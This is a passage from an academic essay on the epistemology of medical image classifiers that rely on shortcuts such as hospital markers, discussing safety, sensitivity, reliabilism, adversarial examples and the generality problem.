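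The Blue Bus case is probably the closest match for the marker. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence of who owned it is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city. Anyone who always blamed the biggest company would be right fairly often, so reliabilism seems to support believing that Blue Bus was responsible. But Vandenburgh holds that nobody could know this from the 80% figure, which doesn't bear directly on who caused this particular crash.

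He thinks that some classifiers provide only this kind of evidence. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that almost never diagnoses it will be right about 98% of the time, even if its outputs are unrelated to who is ill.

The marker classifier is similar. It outputs "pneumonia" for everyone at hospital A, so a doctor who already knows that 90% of A's patients have pneumonia learns nothing from it. A doctor with a mixed pile of X-rays from A and B learns only which hospital's statistics to apply.

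### Safe belief and modal sensitivity

Philosophers have tried to say exactly what is wrong with lucky beliefs by asking what would have happened if things had been slightly different. They call these alternatives possible worlds, and they call a world close if it is very similar to the actual one.

A safe belief is one that could not easily have been false, given how the person formed it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* sets out three versions of the idea:

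- Ernest Sosa's condition is that if the person were to believe the proposition, it would be true.
- Timothy Williamson's is that someone who knows a thing could not easily have been wrong in a similar case.
- Duncan Pritchard's is that the belief is true in most nearby worlds where the person forms it in the same way, and in all the very close ones.

Sosa and Williamson allow no false beliefs in any close world. Pritchard allows a few, provided they are not in the very closest worlds, because he thinks luck comes in degrees. Someone a sniper misses by a centimetre is luckier than someone the sniper misses by a metre.

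Williamson also warns against using his condition as a mechanical test for knowledge, because he thinks that deciding which cases are similar enough already involves judging whether the person knows.

Modal sensitivity is an older condition from Robert Nozick. A belief has it if the person would not hold the belief if it were false. More exactly, in the closest world where the proposition is false, the person does not believe it. If $B(P)$ means that the person believes $P$, and the boxed arrow means "if this were so, that would be so", then Nozick's condition and Sosa's are

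$$\neg P \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow \neg B(P) \qquad \text{and} \qquad B(P) \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow P.$$

These are different claims, though they look like the same claim turned around, because a statement about what would have happened can be true when its reversed form is false. In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, it may be true that if Boris had gone to a party, Olga would still have gone. It doesn't follow that if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have stayed away too, since he might have been keener to go without her there.

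The belief about the stopped clock fails both conditions. If the person had looked a minute later, they would still have believed that it was noon, and they would have been wrong.

### One patient at hospital A

Suppose a woman at hospital A really has pneumonia. Her X-ray has the marker, the classifier outputs "pneumonia", and her doctor believes it.

If she had been healthy but still at A, her X-ray would have had the same marker and the classifier would have given the same output. The doctor would still have believed that she had pneumonia, so the belief fails modal sensitivity. A radiologist's belief based on cloudy patches in her lungs would pass, because without the infection there would have been no patches.

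This verdict assumes that she would still have been at A if she had been healthy. But she might have stayed at home, and then nobody would have run the classifier on her. Zhao (2025), in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*, shows that this matters, because there are two ways to include the method in Nozick's condition. The strict version requires that the classifier not mislead the doctor in the closest world where she is healthy and the doctor uses it on her. The lenient version requires only that the classifier not mislead the doctor in the closest world where she is healthy, whether or not the doctor uses it there. If she would have been at home, the doctor's belief automatically meets the lenient version, however bad the classifier is.

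Zhao thinks this makes the lenient version too weak. In one of the paper's examples, a grandmother correctly believes that her visiting grandson is well, but her eyesight is so bad that she could easily mistake a sick person for a healthy one. If he were sick, other people would tell her he was well, so she would never misjudge his health by looking at him. Her belief passes the lenient version, although she was plainly lucky.

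Even the strict version leaves open which hospital the woman would have been in if she had been healthy. Suppose an ambulance service sends people with signs of pneumonia to A and other patients to B. She would then probably have gone to B, her X-ray would have had no marker, and the classifier would have been right about her. In that case the doctor's belief passes. So whether the belief passes can depend on why the marker and the disease go together, even though the classifier works the same way whatever the reason.

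Failing modal sensitivity is also not very strong evidence that someone lacks knowledge. Zhao discusses Ernie, who drops a bag of rubbish down a chute that has never failed and believes a few moments later that the bag is in the basement. He would have believed this even if the bag had got stuck, so he fails the strict version of sensitivity. Yet he surely knows where the bag is. If he didn't, hardly anyone could know anything by generalising from experience.

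Nozick's condition has another odd result. If the woman had been healthy and someone had replaced her X-ray with a sick patient's, the radiologist would still have believed that no such swap had happened. So by Nozick's condition the radiologist can know that the woman has pneumonia without knowing that she isn't a healthy woman with a swapped X-ray, although the second claim follows from the first. Nozick accepted results like this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts avoiding them as a strong point in favour of safe belief.

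Whether the doctor's belief is safe depends on whether the worlds with a healthy patient at A are close. Vandenburgh suggests treating the patient as someone drawn at random from the people at that hospital. A possibility then counts as close if it is likely enough, given the model's output. For the marker classifier at A,

$$P(\text{healthy} \mid \text{output is "pneumonia"}) = \frac{100}{1{,}000} = 10\%.$$

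He doesn't say how likely is likely enough, but if one patient in ten is healthy, it seems the doctor could easily have been wrong, so the belief is unsafe. The doctor may be justified in believing that the woman has pneumonia, because the classifier is usually right, but doesn't know that she has it.

Now suppose that A has 10,000 patients and only one is healthy. The probability falls to 0.01%, which is low enough for the doctor's belief to count as safe under most thresholds. The belief still fails modal sensitivity if the woman would have been at A even without pneumonia. The classifier hasn't improved, and would still output "pneumonia" for the one healthy patient.

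Many people will feel that the doctor still doesn't know, and they can compare the case to a lottery. Someone who holds one of 10,000 tickets and hasn't heard the result can be very confident of having lost, but most philosophers would deny that this person knows it. Winning is unlikely, but it would have taken only a slightly different draw. If the closeness of a possible world depends on how little would have to change, a world in which the woman is healthy may be close however rare such patients are, because she need only have avoided one infection. A single close world of that kind makes the belief unsafe under Sosa's and Williamson's conditions, while under Pritchard's it depends on whether the world is very close or merely nearby.

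The threshold also raises a problem for Vandenburgh's account of the bus case. If Blue Bus ran 9,999 of every 10,000 buses in the city, the belief that it caused the crash would be safe by his standard, though the evidence would be just as statistical as before. He would need some condition besides safety to explain why nobody could know that Blue Bus caused the crash.

### Which cases are similar?

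Computer scientists can measure how different two images are, for example by averaging the differences between their pixels. Vandenburgh explains why this doesn't show how close two possible worlds are. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to one side, very little about the world would have been different, but many of the pixels would have been. A hacker could also give a healthy patient a record with an image identical to a sick patient's. The distance between the images would be zero, but a lot would have had to happen differently.

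Pixel distance would also make nearly every output of some models unsafe, since researchers can change a model's output by altering a single pixel. Vandenburgh argues that such attacks prevent knowledge only where somebody is reasonably likely to attempt one. A zoo could disguise a mule as a zebra, but visitors to ordinary zoos still know they are looking at zebras.

Vandenburgh is more critical of shortcuts. Suppose a model tells gulls from warblers by whether there is water in the picture. It correctly identifies a gull over water, but would have output "gull" for a warbler in the same place. Vandenburgh concludes that the identification was unsafe, and says this can be true even if the model is very reliable and nobody ever comes across a picture of a warbler over water.

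This is hard to reconcile with his threshold. If only one bird in 10,000 over water is a warbler, that possibility is about as remote as that of the healthy patient in the larger version of hospital A, and the identification should be safe. He admits in a footnote that birds and their backgrounds aren't independent, so treating them as if they were requires some argument. The two standards lead to the same conclusion about the original hospital A, where errors are common, but to different conclusions about shortcuts that almost never fail, the cases that reliabilists and their critics most need to settle.

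A model can also use an irrelevant input without any harm. Vandenburgh's example is a model that has to identify whether $x$ is 0 or 1, but also receives an unrelated input $y$, which is 0 or 1 as well. It calculates

$$z = x + 0.3xy$$

and outputs 1 if $z$ is more than 0.5. When $x$ is 0, $z$ is 0 whatever $y$ is. When $x$ is 1, $z$ is either 1 or 1.3. So the model is always right, although a method for explaining its output could reasonably report that $y$ had contributed.

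DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on two X-rays, one Covid-positive and one negative. The swap lowered the classifier's output for the positive image without changing the diagnosis, but it had a far larger effect on the negative one. A saliency map that highlights a marker is therefore a reason to check whether the marker can change the diagnosis.

### Luck and ability

Guindon (2025), in *Luck and normative achievements*, doubts that knowledge has to be safe. Guindon thinks the usual argument from fake barns is circular. Philosophers accept the safety condition because it explains why Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn, and then say he doesn't know because his belief could easily have been false. People also disagree about whether Henry knows. Colaço and colleagues reported in 2014 that older people were less likely than younger ones to say that someone in his position does.

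Guindon's own argument starts from justified belief. Two jurors know that the defendant had a motive and had threatened the victim, that witnesses saw him at the scene, and that his fingerprints were on the weapon. One concludes that this evidence makes his guilt very likely. The other reaches the same conclusion about the evidence by reading tea leaves. Only the first juror's belief is justified, so justification rules out one sort of luck. But Guindon argues that a person can respond properly to evidence even if they could easily have failed to, and expects the same to be true of knowledge.

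If that is right, Henry may know that he sees a barn, and a doctor may know that a patient has Covid-19 even at a hospital full of SARS patients.

It doesn't rescue the marker classifier, though. Guindon belongs to a tradition called virtue epistemology, which holds that knowledge is true belief that comes from ability. A classifier that responds only to the marker has no ability to detect pneumonia, and is right only because of where the pneumonia patients happen to be. That remains true if A has one healthy patient in 10,000, so this account explains better than the threshold does why many people would deny that the doctor knows. (Pritchard now requires both ability and a kind of safety, according to *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*.)

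Under an ability condition, unlike under explanationism, the doctor doesn't have to know what the classifier responds to, as long as it responds to the right thing. But critics of the doctor's belief would have to find out what that is before they could say whether the condition was met.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the idea of ability to language models that act correctly but explain their actions incorrectly, and treats their success as lucky. This evidence is weaker than a marker test, because a bad explanation doesn't show that the action was lucky. An expert bird-watcher, for example, may be unable to explain an identification that wasn't a guess.

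### Models that work, but that doctors cannot check

A doctor's belief can meet an ordinary safety condition without the doctor knowing that it does. If the classifier responds to the lungs and would also be right in similar cases, the doctor's belief is safe, however opaque the classifier is.

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, propose a more demanding condition, Safety*, under which a person knows something only if their belief could not easily be false relative to their own perspective. In their example, an opaque system predicts a patient's risk of recurring breast cancer, and the doctor has evidence that the system is reliable. They argue that he still doesn't know that the prediction is right, because relative to his perspective it could easily be false. He can't see how the system produced it or check whether it is correct, such systems can malfunction,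 and the stakes are high.

This works well for a doctor who has seen the marker classifier's score of 90% but has never heard of the marker. As far as the doctor can tell, the hospital could be like C, where most of the classifier's positive outputs are wrong. An ordinary safety condition would be met at some hospitals and not at others, though the doctor has the same evidence at each. Safety* can explain why it seems wrong to say that the doctor has knowledge at any of them.

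This view may rule out too much, because doctors rely all the time on pathologists and radiologists whose reasoning they can't inspect, and who also make mistakes. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* accepts that human expertise is opaque, but argues that a colleague and a model still differ in clinical diagnosis, partly because colleagues can answer questions and take responsibility. Questions help, since a radiologist who is asked to look at an image again may notice an error. Responsibility seems less relevant to knowledge, because a colleague who is accountable for a mistake can still make it.

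Laboratory machines are a harder comparison for this view. A doctor can't question a blood analyser and may not know how it works, but would normally say that a patient's test result gives knowledge. Laboratories check these machines on samples with known values. If those checks are enough for Safety*, similar checks on a classifier might be enough too, without anyone having to explain how the classifier works. If they aren't enough, doctors know much less from test results than they think they do.

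The claim that high stakes can take knowledge away is also debatable. It implies that two people with the same evidence from the same system can differ in what they know just because one has more to lose. A simpler view is that the stakes affect how sure a doctor should be before acting.

### Acting without knowledge

Vandenburgh uses the Blue Bus case to argue that trust requires knowledge. The 80% figure isn't enough for a court to stop looking for witnesses or to punish the company. A common explanation is that people should stop investigating a question, or act on the answer, only when they know the answer. If so, a doctor needs to know that a classifier's output is right before accepting it without further inquiry and treating the patient accordingly. Vandenburgh adds that nobody should trust a person who says things they know to be true 90% of the time and makes things up the other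 10%.

Medicine is a poor fit for this rule, because doctors often have to treat patients before they know what is wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that a patient has pneumonia, $U$ the harm of leaving pneumonia untreated and $T$ the harm of giving antibiotics to someone who doesn't need them. If the doctor wants to do the least harm on average, treatment is better when

$$pU > (1-p)T, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{T}{T+U}.$$

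If untreated pneumonia is nine times as harmful as unnecessary antibiotics, the doctor should treat anyone whose probability of pneumonia is above 10%. For the woman at hospital A, it is 90%. Withholding antibiotics from her because the doctor's belief was unsafe would be a bad mistake.

Someone who thinks action requires knowledge could reply that the doctor does know that the woman very probably has pneumonia. Zhao reports that the philosophers Kelly Becker and Sherrilyn Roush similarly hold that Ernie knows only that his rubbish is very likely to be in the basement. This reply saves the rule, but the rule is then no longer an objection to reliable shortcut classifiers, because a doctor who knows about the marker, and knows that 900 of A's 1,000 patients have pneumonia, also knows the probability.

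A doctor who has seen only the classifier's score is in a worse position because they lack evidence about where the score applies, not because a correct diagnosis would be lucky.

*Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* says doctors should have a justified view of whether a system is trustworthy before they act on its predictions, which is closer to what the calculation requires. Doctors may sometimes face legal pressure to use a system. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that a doctor could in principle be liable for not using a high-performing program that would probably have prevented a misdiagnosis, though it treats opacity and unreliability in real use as serious obstacles.

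Knowledge is a more plausible requirement for blame and punishment. The Blue Bus company can fairly complain that its share of the city's buses is no evidence about how its drivers behaved that day. A patient could make a similar complaint if a program flagged her as likely to misuse opioids because of something irrelevant to her own conduct. Vandenburgh notes that people can reasonably object to decisions about them that rely on the wrong features. But this objection is at least partly about fairness, and the woman who gets antibiotics for her pneumonia has little reason to make it.

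He is also right that being probably correct is not always a reason to stop inquiring. The marker classifier is wrong about roughly 100 of A's patients, and its output doesn't show which ones. Looking at the lungs on the X-ray takes a few minutes and could catch many of these errors. So a doctor at A may have good enough reason to start the antibiotics and still have good reason to look at the X-ray.

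## Is a predictive feature wrong if it never fails?

A doctor might refuse to trust a classifier that responds to a marker, even after learning that it will continue to be right nine times in ten. That doctor must object to something about the marker besides the errors it causes. Researchers who study shortcuts have given at least three accounts of what makes a feature wrong.

On the stability account, a feature is wrong if its link to the label breaks when conditions change. Geirhos and colleagues mostly define shortcuts this way. A shortcut is a rule that fits the training pictures and works on new pictures from the same source, but fails on pictures that differ systematically from the training set.

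On the causal account, a feature is wrong if it has no suitable causal connection to the condition. The 2024 survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* describes a spurious correlation as coincidental or due to an outside variable.

On the intention account, a feature is wrong if the designers did not intend the task to depend on it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* takes this view and notes that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. If developers want to sort birds by appearance, the water behind a bird is irrelevant and its correlation with the label is spurious, but the water would be relevant, and the bird's appearance irrelevant, if they wanted to sort by habitat. The survey also separates correlations that exist in nature, such as that between waterbirds and water, from those created by data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on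 the waterbird pictures.

Researchers often mix these accounts. Geirhos and colleagues also call a shortcut a mismatch between the intended rule and the learned one, and they admit that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 65 papers and found that very few used a causal definition, although it is the standard one in statistics. The other definitions depended on whether a correlation was relevant to the task, held up on new data, resembled what a person would use, or did social harm. All of these objections apply to a pneumonia classifier that fails at the next hospital, so it hardly matters which one is fundamental, but it does matter when the feature keeps working.

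### A marker that works at every hospital

Imagine a country where every hospital puts a marker on the X-rays of patients from nursing homes. Infections spread easily in these homes, and 90% of the residents who get an X-ray have pneumonia, against 10% of other patients. A classifier that outputs "pneumonia" whenever it detects the marker is right about 90% of each group. Its accuracy therefore stays at 90% however many of a hospital's patients come from nursing homes. (Something a little like this has happened. In DeGrave and colleagues' Covid-19 data, the patient's position predicted the diagnosis in both datasets.)

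On the stability account, it is hard to say whether the marker is wrong, because Geirhos and colleagues' definition doesn't specify which changes in conditions count. The marker would fail if hospitals stopped using it, but cloudy patches in the lungs would also become a poor sign of pneumonia if another disease that causes them became common. The marker is fine if we count only the changes that doctors will actually meet, but if we count every imaginable change, every feature is wrong.

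Under the causal account, a model that relies on the marker is right for the wrong reason, because living in a nursing home leads to both the marker and the pneumonia, and removing the marker would not cure anyone. Bell and Wang give an example that makes this judgment seem harsh. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Brightness does not move the sea, so the correlation is spurious by the textbook definition, but a model could still predict the tides fairly well from brightness. It seems odd to say that nobody could be justified in believing those predictions.

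The causal account also needs a rule for which connections are suitable. The rule can't allow only causes, because cloudy patches are an effect of pneumonia. People who build clinical prediction models disagree about this. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes one method that uses only causes of the outcome and another that also uses its effects. But if effects are acceptable, so is a chest drain, which is an effect of a pneumothorax. The usual objection to relying on drains is that the classifier will miss untreated patients, which is an objection about errors rather than causes. The review recommends causally related predictors partly because they are less likely to vary between settings, which makes causation a sign of stability.

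On the intention account, the answer depends on what the hospitals wanted. The marker is wrong if they wanted a program that bases its answers on the lungs, but not if they wanted a quick way to decide whom to examine first. Many developers have no such intention, or only a vague one. They can't simply ask for the features a doctor would use, because in medicine they may want a program that does better than people, as Geirhos and colleagues point out. And if they ask only for correct answers, no feature that reliably produces them can be a shortcut.

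### Asthma and the risk of dying

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted features.

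A less accurate program that learned readable rules produced the surprising rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors thought this was probably a true pattern in the data. They considered asthma so dangerous in pneumonia patients that most patients with asthma probably went straight into hospital, often into intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

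The team decided that the neural networks were too risky to use on patients. They knew how to correct for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care, and a network might have learned that pregnancy was safe. Nobody had seen a network use the asthma pattern, but the team inferred that the networks had learned it because the simpler program had. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it.

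Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on one of the project's datasets, of 14,199 patients. It found the asthma pattern again. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care.

Asthma is an awkward case for the causal account, because it really did help patients survive, by getting them into intensive care. The intention account has trouble too, since the designers had deliberately included asthma among the model's inputs. Both accounts have to consider the question the model was supposed to answer, and not just the feature it used. Two different probabilities are involved:

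$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\text{death if sent home} \mid \text{asthma}).$$

The records show a low risk for these patients because of the care they usually get. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know their risk without that care, which is much higher.

The stability account handles this case well. If hospitals used the model to decide whom to admit, they would send patients with asthma home, more of them would die, and the link between asthma and survival would break. Using the model would therefore make it fail. A test at other hospitals could easily miss this, because they probably also rush patients with asthma into intensive care. A reliabilist can say that the model reliably predicted deaths under the usual care, and that nobody had tested it on what would happen without that care.

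However, using a model does not always break the pattern it relies on. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients. The hospital uses tumour growth rate to predict who will survive six months, and treats only those patients. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited. They die even sooner, and the model's AUC stays the same or rises.

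The growth rate is stable, causally connected to survival and what the designers meant the model to use, so it is not the wrong feature on any of the three accounts. The mistake was to infer from a poor outlook that treatment would do little good. A reliabilist can again say that the doctor is justified in expecting the patient to die soon, but not in thinking radiotherapy would be wasted.

A feature's link to the outcome can also weaken without anything being wrong with the feature. If a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors give them a drug that prevents it, the model's predictions will look less accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a treatment that nobody had received before, a fall in AUC after doctors start treating high-risk patients means that using the model helped patients.

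### Patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. In a famous case, a network labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with 99% confidence, after a change that people could not see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that such errors often come from real patterns in the data, whereas many researchers had taken them to be quirks of the networks.

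They treat a feature $f$ as anything that assigns a number to a picture $x$, whose label $y$ is either 1 or −1. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the most damaging small change $\delta$ to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

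A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. It helps with ordinary pictures and fails under attack.

To show that networks use such features, the researchers altered pictures very slightly until a trained network misclassified them, then relabelled them to match its errors. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes and 95.3% for normal training.

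A little visible information may have leaked into that experiment. In a stricter version, the researchers moved every picture of one class to the same wrong class, so anything a person could see pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7%. It must have learned something about real dogs and cats from patterns that people can't see.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues reply that a truly useful feature should also help networks trained in other ways, including without labels. They tested four training methods on the same set of small photographs. The invisible features did worst under one method, where they gave 31% of the performance of the full pictures, while the visible ones gave 79%. Li and colleagues conclude that the invisible features are more like shortcuts. But a pattern can be present in a picture even if some methods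 fail to pick it up, and they agree that the invisible features work well for networks trained with labels.

Other adversarial examples seem to be quirks of a single network. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced Ilyas and colleagues' result, but also made alterations that fooled one network and not others trained in the same way. When they flipped, cropped or rotated these pictures, the network went back to the right label 86% of the time, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time. So being able to fool a model doesn't show that it relies on a real pattern.

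The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that the patterns Ilyas and colleagues found could be real and useful even if people never learn to see them. Many birds have four kinds of colour-detecting cell and see contrasts in each other's feathers that most people can't. Those contrasts are real, and someone studying how birds choose mates might need to know about them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests a more ordinary possibility, that many of the invisible features respond to small parts of visible ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

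Buckner also thinks that some of the patterns may be artefacts, which arise from the way an instrument interacts with the world. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, and a naive listener might think the horn itself had changed. Forecasters who understand the effect use it to measure how fast a storm is moving. Buckner concludes that scientists should try to find out where these patterns come from before discarding or trusting them. Some artefacts are useful for one purpose and misleading for another, so even knowing their origins would not produce a single list of wrong features.

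### Green, grue and the next X-ray

Buckner connects these patterns to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green and people first examine it before some future date, or if it is blue and they don't. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Goodman asked why it is reasonable to project "green" but not "grue" onto new emeralds.

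A classifier's training data raise a similar problem. A rule about markers and a rule about lungs may fit the labels from hospitals A and B equally well and still disagree on X-rays from hospital C. Developers are better off than Goodman's emerald-watcher because they can get X-rays from C today, but they cannot test next year's patients. Doctors therefore have to infer from a limited record that a feature will never fail, even though a philosopher can stipulate it.

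Goodman answered that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have long used it to make predictions. Entrenchment favours cloudy patches over markers, as it should, but it would also count against any pattern that people can't see. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that people find some similarities natural because noticing them helped their ancestors survive. He expected mature sciences to outgrow these instincts, and Buckner thinks neural networks might help. A reliabilist can add that projecting "green" will produce true beliefs and projecting "grue" won't, whether or not anyone can explain the difference. That would justify the belief about the next emerald, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between two untested rules.

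### Strange errors

Even a model that is seldom wrong can make bizarre mistakes. *Learning to Live with Strange Error* (Rathkopf and Heinrichs, 2023) calls an error strange if it results from a change to the input that people can't notice or would think irrelevant, and if it would strike them as wildly wrong if they knew the right answer. Some ordinary photographs produce such errors too, without anyone intending it.

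Rathkopf and Heinrichs think these errors are a problem for reliabilism. Suppose a cancer specialist is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and a program in 990, and they disagree about whether a patient can have chemotherapy. Reliabilism seems to favour the program. Rathkopf and Heinrichs reply, as Humphreys did, that accuracy rates don't show what the errors are like. In Humphreys's example, a man called Roger almost always recognises pictures of cubes but occasionally calls one a hippopotamus. People can usually ignore the nature of the errors when they judge each other, because they make similar kinds of mistake, but they can't assume that a neural network's mistakes will be like theirs.

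If Roger calls even one cube a hippopotamus, that is a reason to look more closely at him. It suggests that he isn't recognising cubes in the way people thought, so his record may not hold up on other pictures. A reliabilist shares that worry, because it is about his future errors. But if he will be right 99% of the time, it isn't clear why calling a cube a hippopotamus should count against him more than calling it a pyramid. The hippopotamus error may even do less harm, because anyone who looks at the picture will catch it.

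Rathkopf and Heinrichs expect programs that choose among hundreds of diseases to make strange errors, such as mistaking a brain tumour for meningitis. They doubt that a yes-or-no diagnosis can be wildly wrong, so their concern about strange errors would not apply to most of the medical classifiers that rely on shortcuts. They also consider rejecting any model whose errors could be too strange, but warn that hospitals might then have to use less accurate ones.

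### What a reliabilist can accept

If a feature is wrong only because its link to the label breaks, pure reliabilists can accept all of these cases. They can say that the nursing-home marker justifies belief as long as it works, and that patterns people can't see are safe to rely on where nobody is likely to attack the model.

Someone who thinks the nursing-home marker is wrong even though it works everywhere has to explain why that matters to a doctor who only wants to know whether a patient has pneumonia. The causal account explains well why it matters when the doctor wants to know what a treatment would do, but a belief about treatment is separate from the diagnosis, and a trial could test it. The designers' intentions matter if they mislead the doctor. A doctor who thinks the program's output is based on the lungs might count living in a nursing home twice as evidence of pneumonia, but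 reliabilists can object to that too, because it leads to false beliefs.

They have more trouble answering a nursing-home resident who doesn't have pneumonia and complains that the program would have given the same output whatever her lungs looked like. Telling her that the program is right about nine residents in ten doesn't address her complaint. She may only be objecting to how the hospital treated her. But if her complaint also shows that the doctor's belief was unjustified, then justification requires more than reliability.

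## Reliable at what, and over which cases? The generality problem

The nursing-home program is right about nine residents in ten, but it is wrong about every resident who doesn't have pneumonia, including the woman who complained. If a doctor's belief is justified only when the program is reliable, reliabilists have to say whether to measure its reliability over all residents or only over those without pneumonia.

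Hospitals A and B give them more figures to choose from. The classifier responds only to the marker, which is on every X-ray from hospitals A and C but on none from B. We can add a hospital D, which uses no markers and where 30% of patients have pneumonia.

| Cases | Outputs that are right | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A and B together | 90% | 0.9 |
| A alone, or B alone | 90% | 0.5 |
| Healthy patients at A | 0% | none |
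| A and B with the markers swapped | 10% | 0.1 |
| C | 10% | 0.5 |
| D | 70% | 0.5 |

For A and B together, the ill patient is at A and the healthy one at B in 81% of the pairs that the AUC compares, so the classifier ranks those pairs correctly. In another 18% both patients are at the same hospital and the classifier can't separate them, which counts as half a success:

$$0.81 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.18) = 0.90.$$

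Within one hospital, both patients in every pair get the same score, so the AUC is 0.5. The classifier is right 90% of the time at A only because 90% of A's patients are ill. At D it is right 70% of the time and misses every case of pneumonia.

Reliabilism is about how often beliefs are true, so accuracy seems a more natural measure of reliability than AUC. But that still leaves four possible figures for reliability, 0%, 10%, 70% and 90%.

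### One belief, many processes

Goldman noticed this difficulty when he proposed reliabilism in 1979, and Conee and Feldman's *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) made it one of the best-known objections to the theory. In their example, Smith has good eyesight and knows trees well. She looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and believes there is a maple near the house.

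Smith believes that the tree she is looking at is a maple. The events in her eyes and brain that produce this belief happen only once, and only a type of process can have a tendency to produce true beliefs. But the process behind her belief belongs to many types at once. She is using her eyes, she is judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and she is identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, because she is looking through glass. Judging maples by their leaves is very reliable, but identifying trees behind solid obstructions mostly isn't, since few obstructions are transparent. Until reliabilists specify the type, their theory has no implications about whether Smith's belief is justified.

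A doctor at A who correctly believes that a woman has pneumonia is in the same position. The doctor's process can be described as believing a computer, believing this classifier, believing it at A, or believing it about somebody who is ill. The last type is right 100% of the time.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must be a general rule, because otherwise reliabilists could decide in advance which beliefs are justified and then pick types to match. (They compare this to saying that horses win races by being "the suitable type" of horse, then looking at the winners to work out what is suitable.) The rule must also give sensible verdicts, and it must not bring in another theory of justification under the name of reliability, as it would if the only two types were "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence".

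They add that reliabilists must also specify the situations in which a process has to be reliable. They borrow the philosopher William Alston's suggestion that a reliable process would produce mostly truths across a wide range of the situations people typically encounter. This doesn't settle which row of the table to use, because the situations a doctor typically encounters depend on where the doctor works.

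Everyday categories don't solve the first problem. You can tell at a glance that there is a tree in the garden, but not how many leaves it has, so "glancing" covers both justified and unjustified beliefs. Conee and Feldman reviewed the other proposals of the time and judged the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

### Sorting processes by evidence

Juan Comesaña proposed in 2006 that the relevant type is forming a particular belief on the basis of particular evidence. The doctor's evidence is that the classifier has output "pneumonia", so the type is believing that a patient has pneumonia on the basis of that output. This general rule sensibly excludes "believing the classifier about somebody who is ill", since the doctor has no separate evidence that the patient is ill.

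But Comesaña's rule doesn't specify which hospitals to include. At A and B, the classifier outputs "pneumonia" 1,000 times and is right 900 times. If we add 1,000 patients from C, it is right 1,000 times out of 2,000. Its reliability falls from 90% to 50%, even though the doctor's evidence is the same in every case.

In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons objects instead that Comesaña ignores how a person gets from the evidence to the belief. A case that Conee and Feldman used against another proposal with very narrow types shows why this could matter. Smith and Jones both look at an elm leaf and notice tiny notches around its edge that only elms have. Smith knows what elms look like. Jones believes that nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches, divides by his "tree number", six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. Anyone who forms that belief from that sight will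 be right, so if the type is narrow enough, Jones's process is as reliable as Smith's. Conee and Feldman think a reliabilist should want to criticise Jones because his numerology doesn't work in general, and that criticism requires a broader type.

Jones is right for the wrong reason, much as a shortcut classifier is. The classifier is 90% reliable if the type of process is "diagnosing pneumonia at A from A's marker", but very unreliable if the type is "diagnosing lung disease from whatever is in the corner of the picture". Both descriptions are accurate, so people who disagree about whether the marker is a good enough basis for belief could choose different types.

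### Statistics about one person

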